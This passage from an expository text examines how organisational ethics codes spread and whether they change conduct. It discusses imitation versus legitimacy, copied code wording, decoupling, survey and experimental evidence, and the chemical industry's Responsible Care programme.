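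It also leaves room for some influence. An odds ratio of 1.7 would matter if it were real, and a sample of 121 doctors is too small to rule it out. Asked what originally influenced them, 57 per cent of the doctors credited salesmen and 7 per cent credited colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before adoption, at 28 per cent, against 5 per cent for salesmen. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model could miss this kind of contagion, because it doesn't separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it.

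Later studies of doctors have found contagion even after allowing for marketing. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar and colleagues (2011) found that the strength of the effect depended partly on how much of the product the earlier adopters used. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports effects of both marketing and contagion among physicians in Manhattan, and puts the social multiplier, the extra effect of marketing that arises because doctors influence one another, at about 11 per cent.

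A trade association that promotes an ethics code is in Lederle's position, because it writes the text, sends it to members and runs the courses. In the German clothing industry, a researcher who knew only when each company adopted the BSCI code and whom its managers talked to might attribute the code's spread to peers when the trade association was responsible. To avoid this, she would need to know which companies the association approached and when.

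The association could also run an experiment by inviting half its members, chosen at random, to a workshop on the code. The researcher would then compare uninvited firms that have the same number of close peers. If those with more invited peers adopt the code sooner, hidden similarity can't easily explain the difference, because chance decided which peers were invited.

Researchers can sometimes watch imitation directly. Still and Strang (2009), reviewed by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, followed an elite bank as it looked for practices to borrow. The bank chose to imitate highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. This is good evidence that the bank copied others, but we can learn little from one bank about how common such copying is.

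### Need first, legitimacy later

Many sociologists have tried to infer motives from the order of adoption instead. The standard example is Tolbert and Zucker's (1983) study of civil service reform between 1880 and 1935, under which American cities began to hire officials on merit rather than political connections. Where a state required the reform, its cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt early, but not whether it would adopt later.

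Tolbert and Zucker inferred that the first cities to adopt civil service reform had problems it could solve, while later cities adopted it because people had come to expect it of a properly run city. This became known as the two-stage model. Applied to ethics codes, it predicts that firms with a history of bribery or accidents will adopt first, and that firms with little to fix will follow once people expect a respectable firm to have a code.

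The comparison with states that required the reform is useful because it shows how adoption looks when the cause is known. The inference about late adopters is weaker because it relies on the absence of a relationship, which can have causes other than a search for legitimacy.

The threshold example can produce much the same pattern, even though no firm in it imitates another or cares about legitimacy. Suppose half the firms have frequent accidents and a mean threshold of 8, while the other half have few accidents and a mean threshold of 12. The standard deviation is 3 in each half, and the pressure still rises by one a year.

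| | Hazard in year 4 | Hazard in year 13 | Share yet to sign when year 13 begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent accidents | 4.6% | 48% | 9% |
| Few accidents | 0.25% | 26% | 50% |

In year 4, a firm with frequent accidents is about 18 times as likely to sign the code as a firm without them, but by year 13 it is less than twice as likely. Most accident-prone firms have signed by then, and the few that haven't are unusually reluctant for some other reason. With so few of them left, a researcher could easily find no significant effect of accidents and conclude that the late adopters were merely conforming.

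Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) looked at what organisations adopted as well as when. They studied total quality management, a set of methods for finding and fixing faults in how work is done, in a sample of more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters tended to take on the standard version and gained legitimacy. This is better evidence for the two-stage model than timing alone, because a hospital that was only late in responding to its own problems would still have some reason to choose methods that suited those problems.

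Late hospitals may, however, have used the standard version because they could read about what had worked for the hospitals that experimented first. Conforming would then be partly a result of learning, and the legitimacy it brought might be a welcome side effect.

Kennedy and Fiss also studied quality management in American hospitals, and found that early and late adopters alike hoped for both efficiency and legitimacy. They objected to the assumption that the two motives are alternatives, and argued that early and late adopters differed in how their managers saw the decision, with early adopters hoping to gain and later ones more afraid of losing out. A late adopter of an ethics code might similarly fear both a fine and embarrassment. If Kennedy and Fiss are right, when a firm adopted its code is poor evidence of its motives.

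That evidence has problems too, since managers may not remember or admit why they adopted a code. Board minutes or customer letters written before the decision would be harder to distort afterwards.

### What shared wording can show

The text of a code can be better evidence of copying than its date. Two firms under the same pressure might both decide to forbid gifts from suppliers, but they are unlikely to write the same 30-word sentence independently. Shared sentences therefore make copying very likely, but they don't show who copied whom, because both firms may have used a third text, such as a law firm's template or the association's model code.

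The disclosure rule in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave American companies good reason to look for a text to copy, although the SEC had said that codes should vary from company to company. *The Cut and Paste Society* (Holder-Webb and Cohen, 2012) examined the codes of 75 American firms in five industries, mostly as they stood in 2004. It found that content and language had converged, and that much of the wording was vague and did little to constrain the firms. Someone at one company said her chief executive's instruction was to "go and find out what others are doing" and put together something similar.

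Unlike the other sections, those on financial reporting combined some standard legal text with concrete guidance and emphatic language about keeping the accounts honest. Holder-Webb and Cohen take this to mean that companies saw fraudulent reporting as the cause of the recent scandals. A single similarity score for a whole code can therefore mislead, because a company may copy the parts it thinks unimportant and work hard on the rest.

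Forster, Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *Commonality in Codes of Ethics*, compared the codes of S&P 500 companies, and separately those of a sample of small firms, using texts from the first half of 2008. They found many shared sentences and a few codes that were practically identical. They thought their results were consistent with pressure on smaller firms to conform. They also distinguished legal statements, which often have to be repeated, from statements of a company's values, which they thought should be more original.

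A count of shared sentences can overstate how much one organisation copied from another, because both may have used the same source. Suppose Calder's code has 100 sentences and 40 of them also appear in a rival's code. If 25 of the 40 restate a legal requirement and another 10 come from the association's model text, only five might show that Calder copied its rival, and Calder may have written those five first. A researcher needs dated versions of both codes to tell which organisation copied the other. Copied mistakes are especially helpful, such as a reference in Calder's code to a department that only the rival has.

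Neither study shows that imitation caused companies to adopt codes. According to a survey that Holder-Webb and Cohen cite, 94 of the 100 largest transnational corporations had published codes before the 2002 act. A company that had its own code for years might replace it with standard text after a change in the law. It would then have copied the wording, but not its original decision to have a code.

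Counting the topics that codes share gives weaker evidence of imitation than counting the sentences they share. Lyken-Segosebe, Donald and Braxton (2023), in *Codes of conduct for undergraduate teaching in the top-400 universities*, searched the websites of 100 universities for codes that contained any of 11 rules, such as keeping office hours or grading on merit. They expected universities in the same international field to resemble each other, but described the pressure to post such codes as "tepid".

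| | Ranked 1–200 | Ranked 201–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities in the sample | 50 | 50 |
| Had a code with at least one of the rules | 19 | 33 |
| Average number of rules in those codes | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Average number of the three rules on moral behaviour | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Lower-ranked universities were more likely to have a code, and their codes covered more. Lyken-Segosebe and her co-authors suggest that these universities copy one another to improve their reputations, but also that they may care more about teaching or have more trouble with it, which could explain the pattern without imitation. Roughly two-thirds of the difference in the number of rules comes from the three on moral behaviour, which forbid sexual relationships with students in one's class, harassment, and turning up drunk or drugged. Breaking these rules can have legal consequences, so the universities' lawyers may have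 been worried about the same lawsuits.

The study can be hard to interpret as a test of convergence because it looked at each university only once, and the universities may have been much less alike, or more alike, ten years earlier. Two codes can also both forbid harassment without sharing a sentence. An earlier study by Lyken-Segosebe and other colleagues found such codes at 95 per cent of the research-intensive American universities it sampled, compared with 52 per cent in this international sample, which suggests that national conditions matter a good deal.

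### When copying is sensible

Copied wording sometimes shows that a company didn't care about its code, as people often assume, but a careful company may also have good reasons to copy. Manski mentions work by Conlisk (1980) showing that imitating better-informed people can be best when making decisions is costly. A firm with 30 employees is unlikely to write a better rule on bribery than an association that has consulted lawyers and seen how the rule worked elsewhere. Standard wording also makes it easier for customers to compare suppliers, and for an accountant to move between employers without learning a new set of rules.

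Codes may also share wording because of how lawyers draft them. Holder-Webb and Cohen report a reviewer's comment that lawyers normally draw on collections of standard text, which might explain much of the copying they found. They replied that their conclusion still held, because a code assembled this way was unlikely to be meant to constrain behaviour. That inference seems hasty, since a lawyer who expects a clause to be enforced may reuse existing wording because courts have already settled its meaning.

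Copying works best where firms face the same problem. Calder can safely take its gift rule from the association, since a bribe is much the same in a paint factory as in a pigment factory. It should be more careful with a rule on waste water, because a model text that covers only tanks will miss Calder's storm drain. A researcher can therefore learn more from the places where a firm needed to change the text than from how much it copied. If Calder added a rule about the drain, the other 95 copied sentences are little reason to doubt that somebody thought about the code.

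Widespread copying makes the number of adopters less informative. A list of ten signatories looks the same whether all ten firms examined the code and decided it was good, or one did and the other nine copied it. An eleventh firm can rely on ten judgements in the first case but only one in the second.

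## Whether a code is used inside the organisation

A night-shift supervisor at Calder Pigments has to decide whether to hold back a failed tank of waste water. We can predict little about his decision from the wording of the company's code, whether the company copied it from a rival or wrote it itself. To find out whether an organisation uses its code, researchers have to look at its budgets, managers and staff. Most of what they have learned comes from asking people.

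### How the gap arises and lasts

The code can go unused at Calder without anyone deciding to ignore it. Suppose the board votes for it in March but leaves that year's budget unchanged, so the supervisors get no test kits and keep judging the waste water by eye. The head of production assumes the code is the lawyers' responsibility, and the lawyers think their work ended when it was signed. A supervisor who releases a tank of water that violates the code faces no penalty, and the company still pays the night shift by volume.

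These faults reinforce one another. Because nobody is responsible for the code, nobody asks for money to carry it out. Without test kits, a manager has no results to prove that someone broke a rule, so she can't fairly punish them. New supervisors soon learn from the old ones that the code is only there to show visitors.

The bonus may do the most harm, because it rewards people for breaking the rule. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) cites Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), who found that people with specific goals, especially goals with money attached, were more likely to behave unethically than people who only had to do their best. If that holds at Calder, a volume target makes people more likely to break the code even when no manager asks for a shortcut.

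Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where companies responded locally, without coordination across the firm, some gaps between the two were intentional and others emerged without being planned.

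Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) point out in *Decoupling revisited* that an organisation may lack either the will or the capacity to put a policy into practice. The difference matters to an association that wants its members to use its code, because a free course may help a member that doesn't know how to test waste water but won't help one that doesn't want to. Bromley and her co-authors interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco about strategic plans, and 93 said they had a plan or were writing their first. Some charities had become fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. The documents they called strategic plans also varied enormously. A survey that recorded only whether a charity had a plan would have put them all in one category, and surveys of ethics codes often record only whether an organisation has a code.

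The gap between adopting a code and using it can last for years if the people who could close it don't want to. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American companies came under pressure to buy back their own shares, and some adopted buyback programmes that they didn't carry out. Companies were more likely to do this when their top executives had power over the board. A board that can't overrule its chief executive is probably just as unlikely to make him implement a code he signed to please somebody else.

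### When the practice misses its purpose

Calder could fix all of this and still fail. In the example from the first section, every supervisor follows the procedure, but most of the solvent leaves through a storm drain that the drafters didn't consider. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, in which the organisation does what its policy requires but the practice doesn't achieve its purpose. They contrast it with policy–practice decoupling, in which the organisation doesn't carry out the policy.

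Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two. Outsiders increasingly demand transparency and accountability, which makes it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out. But the demand for proof can also cause problems. Wijen (2014), whose argument Dick and Coule (2020) set out in *Non-Conformance with Regulatory Codes in the Non-Profit Sector*, thinks that people who write standards face a trade-off. They can get organisations to comply by writing clear, universal rules, rewarding those who follow them and inspecting everyone, but the same rules may then suit local conditions badly. In Wijen's example, a flat ban on child labour can hinder efforts to reduce poverty in places where families depend on children's earnings.

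When it is hard to tell whether a practice works, Bromley and Powell expect the organisation to become more complex internally, to keep reforming without end, and to shift resources away from its core goals. Calder, for example, might create a water department, appoint an auditor to check it, and introduce a new testing procedure every spring because the river is still dirty, when sealing the drain might have cost less than any of these measures.

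Their claim about which gap is more common comes from a review and critique of existing research, not from a count. A count would be difficult because a researcher would need to know what each practice achieved, and the result would depend on whose goals she had in mind. Bromley and colleagues include recycling programmes that an organisation runs well but that contribute little to its main goals. A youth charity's recycling may do nothing for young people but still reduce waste, which is presumably what the supporters of recycling wanted. For an ethics code, the goal that matters is the change its drafters hoped for, whether or not it also serves the firm's goals.

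Studies of whether companies use their codes mostly can't show what the codes achieve. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for researchers to study how companies' social responsibility activities affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

### Pressure from outside and commitment at the top

Companies that use their codes seem to differ from the rest partly in who wanted the code. In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) used survey and archival data to compare how outside pressure and top managers' commitment influence two kinds of ethics practices, those integrated into a company's ordinary work and those easily decoupled from it. The data generally supported their prediction that outside pressure would encourage the easily decoupled practices, while top managers' commitment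 would encourage both kinds.

This makes a code on a website hard to interpret, because a chief executive who is committed to ethics and one who is only nervous would both put it there. Considering ethics in promotion decisions is better evidence of commitment. In a companion paper, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), the same researchers found that the scope of a company's ethics programme depended more on the company's environment, while the way the programme tried to control behaviour depended more on managers' commitment. A large programme may therefore mainly reflect heavy outside scrutiny.

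In the survey of senior financial executives discussed earlier, Stevens and colleagues (2005) found that some outside pressure did make companies more likely to use their codes in strategic decisions. According to a press release on Newswise, pressure from customers, suppliers and shareholders was far more effective than pressure from regulators, courts, government bodies and interest groups, which often led companies to adopt policies without following them up. Executives were also more likely to use the code if training took place regularly, and if they believed that the code helped employees with grey areas or improved the firm's reputation. Stevens and colleagues give Enron as a warning, because its ethics code ran to more than 60 pages but they saw little evidence that its executives applied it to strategic decisions.

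The two results fit together if regulators often ask only whether a code exists, as the SEC did under section 406, while a large customer deals with the firm all year and can switch to another supplier. Bromley and colleagues mention a consistent result from a study of stock exchanges around the world, which found decoupling more likely where exchanges had spread through coercion. However, Stevens and colleagues relied on executives' own accounts of both the pressure and their use of the code, and an executive who takes the code seriously may simply pay more attention to customers who mention it.

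The sample also can't fully support their doubt about whether legal mandates can constrain executives, because every company in it already had a code. A mandate might do little at those companies but still have some effect at companies that would otherwise never have written a code.

Appointing an ethics officer can be a sign of real adoption or of imitation. It looks like commitment, since the company pays a salary and makes someone responsible for the code. Yet Power (1997), whom Bromley and colleagues quote, regards new units for handling audits as a first sign of decoupling, because they can deal with the auditors while the rest of the organisation carries on as before. A company can likewise hire an ethics officer and give her no staff. *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity*, which studies the ethics officer position, accordingly distinguishes between adopting the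 position and implementing it.

### What employees see at work

Kaptein tried to measure how much each part of a company's effort matters. He sent questionnaires to a panel of Americans who worked for organisations with more than 200 employees, and 2,390 of them replied. They reported how often in the past year they had seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, various kinds of misconduct, such as misleading customers. The scale ran from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average over the 15 kinds in the final analysis was 1.4. Respondents also answered questions about their employer's code and how their managers behaved.

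The table shows the relationship between each factor and the misconduct that employees observed. A negative number means the factor is associated with less misconduct. The last column shows each relationship after controlling for the other five factors and the employee's age, sex, workplace and rank.

| Factor, as the employee saw it | Correlation on its own | Coefficient with all factors included |
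|---|---|---|
| The organisation has a code | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| How often the organisation communicates about it | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| How clear, accessible and useful the communication is | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| How many issues the code covers | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| How well senior managers support it | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| How well local managers support it | −0.52 | −0.37 |

Having a code accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in observed misconduct, and all six factors together accounted for 30.4 per cent. Managers' support had the strongest relationship with observed misconduct, especially support from managers in the employee's own unit. Among employees who gave both senior and local managers low ratings, none of the other factors made a significant difference. If this reflects cause and effect, a company whose managers ignore the code would waste money on better posters or a longer code.

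How much each factor explains is less certain than how much they explain together. Kaptein added the factors to the model one after another, so any variation that two factors both explain is attributed to the one added first. Content, for example, explained an additional 10.5 percentage points when added straight after the existence of a code, but only 1.7 when added after communication. The rating of local managers would explain about 27 per cent of the variation on its own (the square of 0.52), nearly as much as all six factors together.

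That rating also measures more than support for the code. Employees said whether their managers were good role models, set reasonable goals, and would never authorise unethical conduct to meet business goals. Someone who had just reported seeing managers mislead customers could hardly agree with the last statement. The misconduct may therefore have lowered the rating, and part of the 30.4 per cent may come from asking a similar question twice. Kaptein acknowledges that misconduct could affect what employees think of their managers, but considers this unlikely.

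The small positive numbers at the top of the last column suggest that codes and frequent reminders are associated with more misconduct when the other factors are equal. Kaptein plausibly suggests that companies may adopt codes because they have a problem, and that employees who know the rules may notice more breaches. The method may also have produced the result. Kaptein writes that he excluded people without a code from the analyses of the other factors, but then the existence of a code couldn't have varied among those who remained. The number of people in his regressions also doesn't fall, although 29 per cent of them reported no code or were unsure. Given these problems, a coefficient of 0.05 is weak evidence.

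### What people say and what they do

Kaptein summarises a review of 79 studies, of which 35 per cent found that codes were effective, 16 per cent found a weak relationship, 33 per cent found no significant one, and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive. The results probably differ partly because researchers measure different things. They may ask people what they would do, ask what they have seen others do, or look up what companies did.

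Asking people what they would do lets a researcher run an experiment. *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions* (Koetz and Hudson, 2025) used scenarios about Alex, a new manager who is choosing a supplier when one of the bidders sends a gift. The scenarios varied how clearly the company's code dealt with gifts, how severely the company punished breaches, and whether Alex's colleagues kept the gifts they received. Because people may not admit what they would do themselves, the researchers also asked participants to predict what Alex would do.

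In the main experiment, with 374 participants, colleagues' behaviour had the strongest effect on the intention to keep a gift. Where colleagues kept their gifts, a clear rule backed by punishment reduced that intention. A clear rule without punishment did not, and punishment without a clear rule could increase it. An older exercise with business students, which Kaptein cites, also suggested that codes work only with sanctions. For Calder, where the old supervisors release failed tanks, these results imply that the company needs both the rule and the penalty, although the gifts in the experiment were imaginary and no participant's bonus or job was at stake.

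In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for people who work in computing. The ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them drawn from real ones. About half the participants, chosen at random, learned that the code was the backbone of their fictional employer's culture and saw a short version of it. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

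The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. Leaving out the two students who seemed not to have read it didn't change this. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. On the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two options, compared with 59 per cent of the others. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance. The experiment also compared the code with a general statement about ethics, so it doesn't show how people would behave with neither. And the developers had no managers to back up the code, while in Kaptein's survey support from managers had the strongest link to conduct.

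Knowing about a news story may have influenced the students more than the ethics code did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars look cleaner during tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the students who recognised the story may already have been more interested in ethics.

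Fewer studies have followed companies over time. In 1994 Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption ran a campaign for written codes, and many companies and trade associations adopted them. Researchers then surveyed 17 of these companies repeatedly over seven months. Perceived conduct didn't change overall, and the moral climate may have got worse. The companies had apparently imposed their codes from the top and emphasised discipline over ethics training, and they had appointed nobody to advise staff on ethical questions.

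These companies stressed discipline, so the case is a reason not to expect too much from penalties alone. But seven months is a short time for habits to change, and the repeated questionnaires covered only adopters, so they can't rule out that conduct would have deteriorated without the codes. Staff who had just learned the rules might also have judged the same conduct more harshly than before, which could have hidden a real improvement.

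All these studies rely on what people said. Kaptein describes two that avoid this problem by using records of what companies did. Mathews (1987) looked at 202 large American firms and found that neither having a code nor its content significantly reduced unethical behaviour. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) found that codes didn't lead to fewer violations of health and safety rules. Kaptein objects that neither study measured whether managers supported the code, so companies that used their codes may have been mixed in with companies that didn't. The objection is fair, but the evidence for well-supported codes still comes only from surveys and responses to hypothetical gifts. Official records also miss breaches that nobody detected.

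### Writing a substitute code

An organisation that dislikes a code can write a different one instead of using it or pretending to. *Setting Your Own Standards* (Okhmatovskiy and David, 2012) calls this substitution and examines it in Russia, where the securities regulator issued a national code of corporate governance in 2002. The 86-page code covered matters such as boards, dividends and shareholder meetings. Compliance was voluntary, but the regulator recommended that firms disclose in their annual reports how far they complied. Many firms couldn't meet all the requirements, so they wrote their own governance codes and drew investors' attention to those.

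The substitutes differed a great deal. The national code required at least a quarter of the directors, and no fewer than three, to be independent, and gave seven criteria for independence. The company YuTK required three independent directors on a board of 11, which would have met the national rule. It used eight criteria, some stricter than the regulator's and some looser. AvtoVaz said independent directors were important but gave no number.

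Okhmatovskiy and David found that firms were more likely to write their own code if outsiders could easily see their governance practices and if similar firms had already written one. Firms that relied more on people who valued good governance wrote more demanding codes. Imitation therefore helps to explain which firms wrote a code, but a firm that followed its peers could still write a strict one. However, the comparison concerns the content of the codes, and a firm can ignore even a precise rule.

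Companies can also develop a substitute code as a group. When the oil company Amoco came under pressure to accept the Valdez Principles, a strict set of environmental standards, it joined other large corporations in developing alternative principles for disclosing environmental data. An outsider who recorded only whether Amoco had adopted or refused a code would miss that it responded to pressure to accept one code by helping to develop another.

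### Departing from a code and giving reasons

An organisation can also accept that a code applies to it, break a particular rule and explain why. Many national governance codes allow this under the principle of "comply or explain". A complete explanation lets outsiders judge whether the departure makes sense.

Dick and Coule studied two British charities that departed from governance codes. One was a museum whose admission fees didn't cover its costs, so it set up a trading company to run catering and corporate events. The same man sat on the museum's board, served as its unpaid chief executive and drew a salary as head of the trading company. British rules don't normally let charities pay their trustees, but the museum got special permission from the regulator. Staff and trustees argued that the museum needed the trading income to survive and that the arrangement led to better decisions.

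The museum disclosed the arrangement only in part. The governance section of its annual return to the regulator didn't mention that the chief executive had a paid job at the trading company. Its staff handbook and annual return covered fire, health and safety and much else, but contained no policy on conflicts of interest. The chief executive also said he bought an exhibit after consulting three of his fellow trustees. He told the other three at their next meeting.

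The other charity campaigned for people with disabilities. According to its annual return, the trustees set its direction, but in interviews trustees and staff said staff made most of the key decisions and the board stepped in only if staff strayed from the charity's mission. They thought this was right for an organisation that existed to give disabled people more power. They also remembered a former director who had spent heavily on taxis while people with learning disabilities emptied the bins, and said this had influenced how the charity now worked.

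That may be a good reason to depart from the code, but the charity gave it to researchers and not to the regulator. Its public filings therefore differed from its practice in the way Meyer and Rowan described in 1977. Dick and Coule point out that people in both charities saw their departures as a rational way to serve the mission. People nearly always have such reasons, so an outsider learns more from whether an organisation discloses a departure than from how well its staff defend it. The study used 12 interviews in two charities, so it can show how people justify departures but not how many organisations make them.

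### Signs that an organisation uses its code

No single observation proves that an organisation uses its code. An outsider with some access could look for the signs below, but each can mislead.

| Sign | Why it suggests use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money and staff for the code, renewed after the first year | Training, testing and investigation cost money | The spending may go on procedures that miss the code's purpose |
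| A named officer who reports to the board | Somebody has to answer for failures | The officer may deal with outsiders while everyone else carries on as before |
| Regular training | Staff can't follow rules they don't know | Attendance doesn't show understanding, and frequent communication counted for little in Kaptein's survey |
| Staff who can apply a rule to a new case | They have understood the rule | They may know the rule and still break it when their colleagues do |
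| Changes to bonuses and targets | The company has stopped paying people to break the code | Managers may reward volume informally |
| Penalties for breaches, including breaches by senior people | Staff learn that the rules are real | A company may punish only juniors, and an empty record can mean good conduct or no inspection |
| Decisions in which the company gave up money to follow the code | Pretence would have been cheaper | The company chooses which decisions to publicise and may have had other reasons |
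| Published departures, with reasons | Somebody compared the practice with the code | The disclosure may be partial, as the museum's was |
| Employees' anonymous reports of misconduct | They see what outsiders can't | Training may make them notice more, so the numbers can rise as conduct improves |
| Fewer fines, accidents or official violations | They don't depend on the company's own account | Inspectors may have looked less often, or conduct may have been good before the code |

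An outsider can avoid some of these problems by choosing the cases herself instead of asking the company for an example. She could pick a month and ask Calder for the results of every waste-water test, the time each tank emptied, and the orders due that month. If supervisors held back failed tanks even when a large order was late, the code probably influences their decisions. If Calder can't produce the results, it may not have budgeted for enough test kits.

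## Whether members of code-issuing associations behave better

An inspector who went through a month of Calder Pigments' test results could tell whether Calder uses its code, but not whether the association's members pollute less than they would have if they hadn't joined. Comparing members with firms that never joined may mislead, because firms that choose to join often already differ from the rest.

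### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose these are the average amounts of solvent that plants in Calder's industry release each year.

| | Year before the code | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 100 tonnes | 80 tonnes | −20 tonnes (−20%) |
| Other plants | 50 tonnes | 40 tonnes | −10 tonnes (−20%) |

Members released twice as much as other plants both before the code existed and in the last year, and both groups cut their releases by a fifth. So members' higher releases in the last year are not evidence that the code made them worse, nor is their cut evidence that it made them better.

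A before-and-after comparison with a control group avoids both mistakes. The researcher takes the change among members and subtracts the change among non-members, which is an estimate of what members would have done anyway. Members cut 10 tonnes more than non-members, but both groups cut the same percentage. If a cheaper cleaning process let every plant cut the same share of its solvent, percentages are the right comparison and the code had no effect. If a new law made every plant cut 10 tonnes, the code accounts for the members' extra 10 tonnes.

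The method removes differences between the groups that stay constant, but not those that change over time. A firm might join because a new owner had already decided to improve its conduct, in which case the code's estimated effect would include the effect of that decision. Or it might join after a year that was unusually bad by chance, and would have improved the next year anyway.

Researchers can sometimes learn more about the effect of membership by finding an outside influence on joining, which economists call an instrument. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining an environmental programme becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana.

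Suppose that 60 per cent of firms with a plant under such pressure join, compared with 20 per cent of other firms. Plants in Louisiana release 76 tonnes on average if they belong to the first group of firms, and 80 if they belong to the second. The pressure raised membership by 40 percentage points and was associated with average releases 4 tonnes lower. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives an estimate that joining cut releases by 10 tonnes at the plants of firms that joined because of the pressure.

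The calculation works only if pressure in New Jersey affects plants in Louisiana only through membership. If Dow develops a cleaner process for New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana, the calculation wrongly attributes the improvement in Louisiana to the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger have to assume such transfers are unimportant. Their statistical tests didn't contradict this assumption, but such tests can't prove it.

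### What the chemical industry promised after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' opinion of their own chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable view dropped from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that people who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the large companies concluded they could do little about public opinion on their own.

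The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, the handling of products after sale, and relations with neighbours, including emergency plans.

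Members promised to do certain things, but not to achieve any particular result. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never did.

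The association did have gentler means of persuasion through the thousands of meetings it held each year, where the leading companies could share methods and put pressure on the laggards. If organisations respond to shame, shared norms and good examples, these meetings should have had some effect.

### Members' pollution

King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the toxic releases that American plants have had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

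The 130 firms in Responsible Care in 1990 were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms. They also tended to operate in dirtier parts of the industry, and their plants tended to release more pollution than similar plants there. A raw comparison with non-members would therefore have made members look worse even before the programme could affect their behaviour.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, but that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during those years. They also compared improvement before and after the programme began. After 1989, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. This difference remained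 when they controlled for permanent differences between firms, though they had three years of data from before the programme.

Two explanations would be more favourable to Responsible Care. Members may have reported their releases more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may also have led non-members to cut their releases. Its codes directed members to check their suppliers' and customers' environmental practices, and it may have led campaigners to focus on firms outside the programme. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade. If Responsible Care caused part of that fall among non-members, comparing the two groups understates its effect.

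Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, used outside influences on joining to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between members and non-members. Using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so joining would have offset roughly four years of reductions.

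That estimate is less certain than it sounds. The earlier draft covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main result was not statistically significant and was compatible with anything from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. In the same draft, members' plants appeared to pollute about 20 per cent more than comparable ones, but only 3 to 5 per cent more after Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for selection.

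Single-plant firms had no sister plants to supply an outside influence, so the researchers relied partly on whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. But a firm that joined in the 1980s to lobby against regulation may have been slower to cut its pollution in the 1990s. In that case, the method would attribute the slower cuts to the code when the firm's attitude had caused them.

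They also criticise King and Lenox for estimating plants' size in earlier years from self-reported changes in output. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors could hide a real effect of membership, whether good or bad.

King and Lenox suggest that promising to pollute less could lead a firm to pollute more because membership worked as a kind of insurance. A firm accused of negligence could say that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones. With less to fear from regulators and campaigners, a member might have spent less on pollution control. None of these studies observed managers making that choice, so this is only a possible explanation of the result.

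The pollution studies used different samples and methods, and none found good evidence that Responsible Care led members to cut pollution faster before 2002.

### Members' accidents

The same programme looks much better when judged by accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as the outside influence on joining, arguing that it would affect a firm's decision to join but not the number of accidents at its plants. They estimated that membership cut accidents by 69 per cent, or about three a year per 100 plants.

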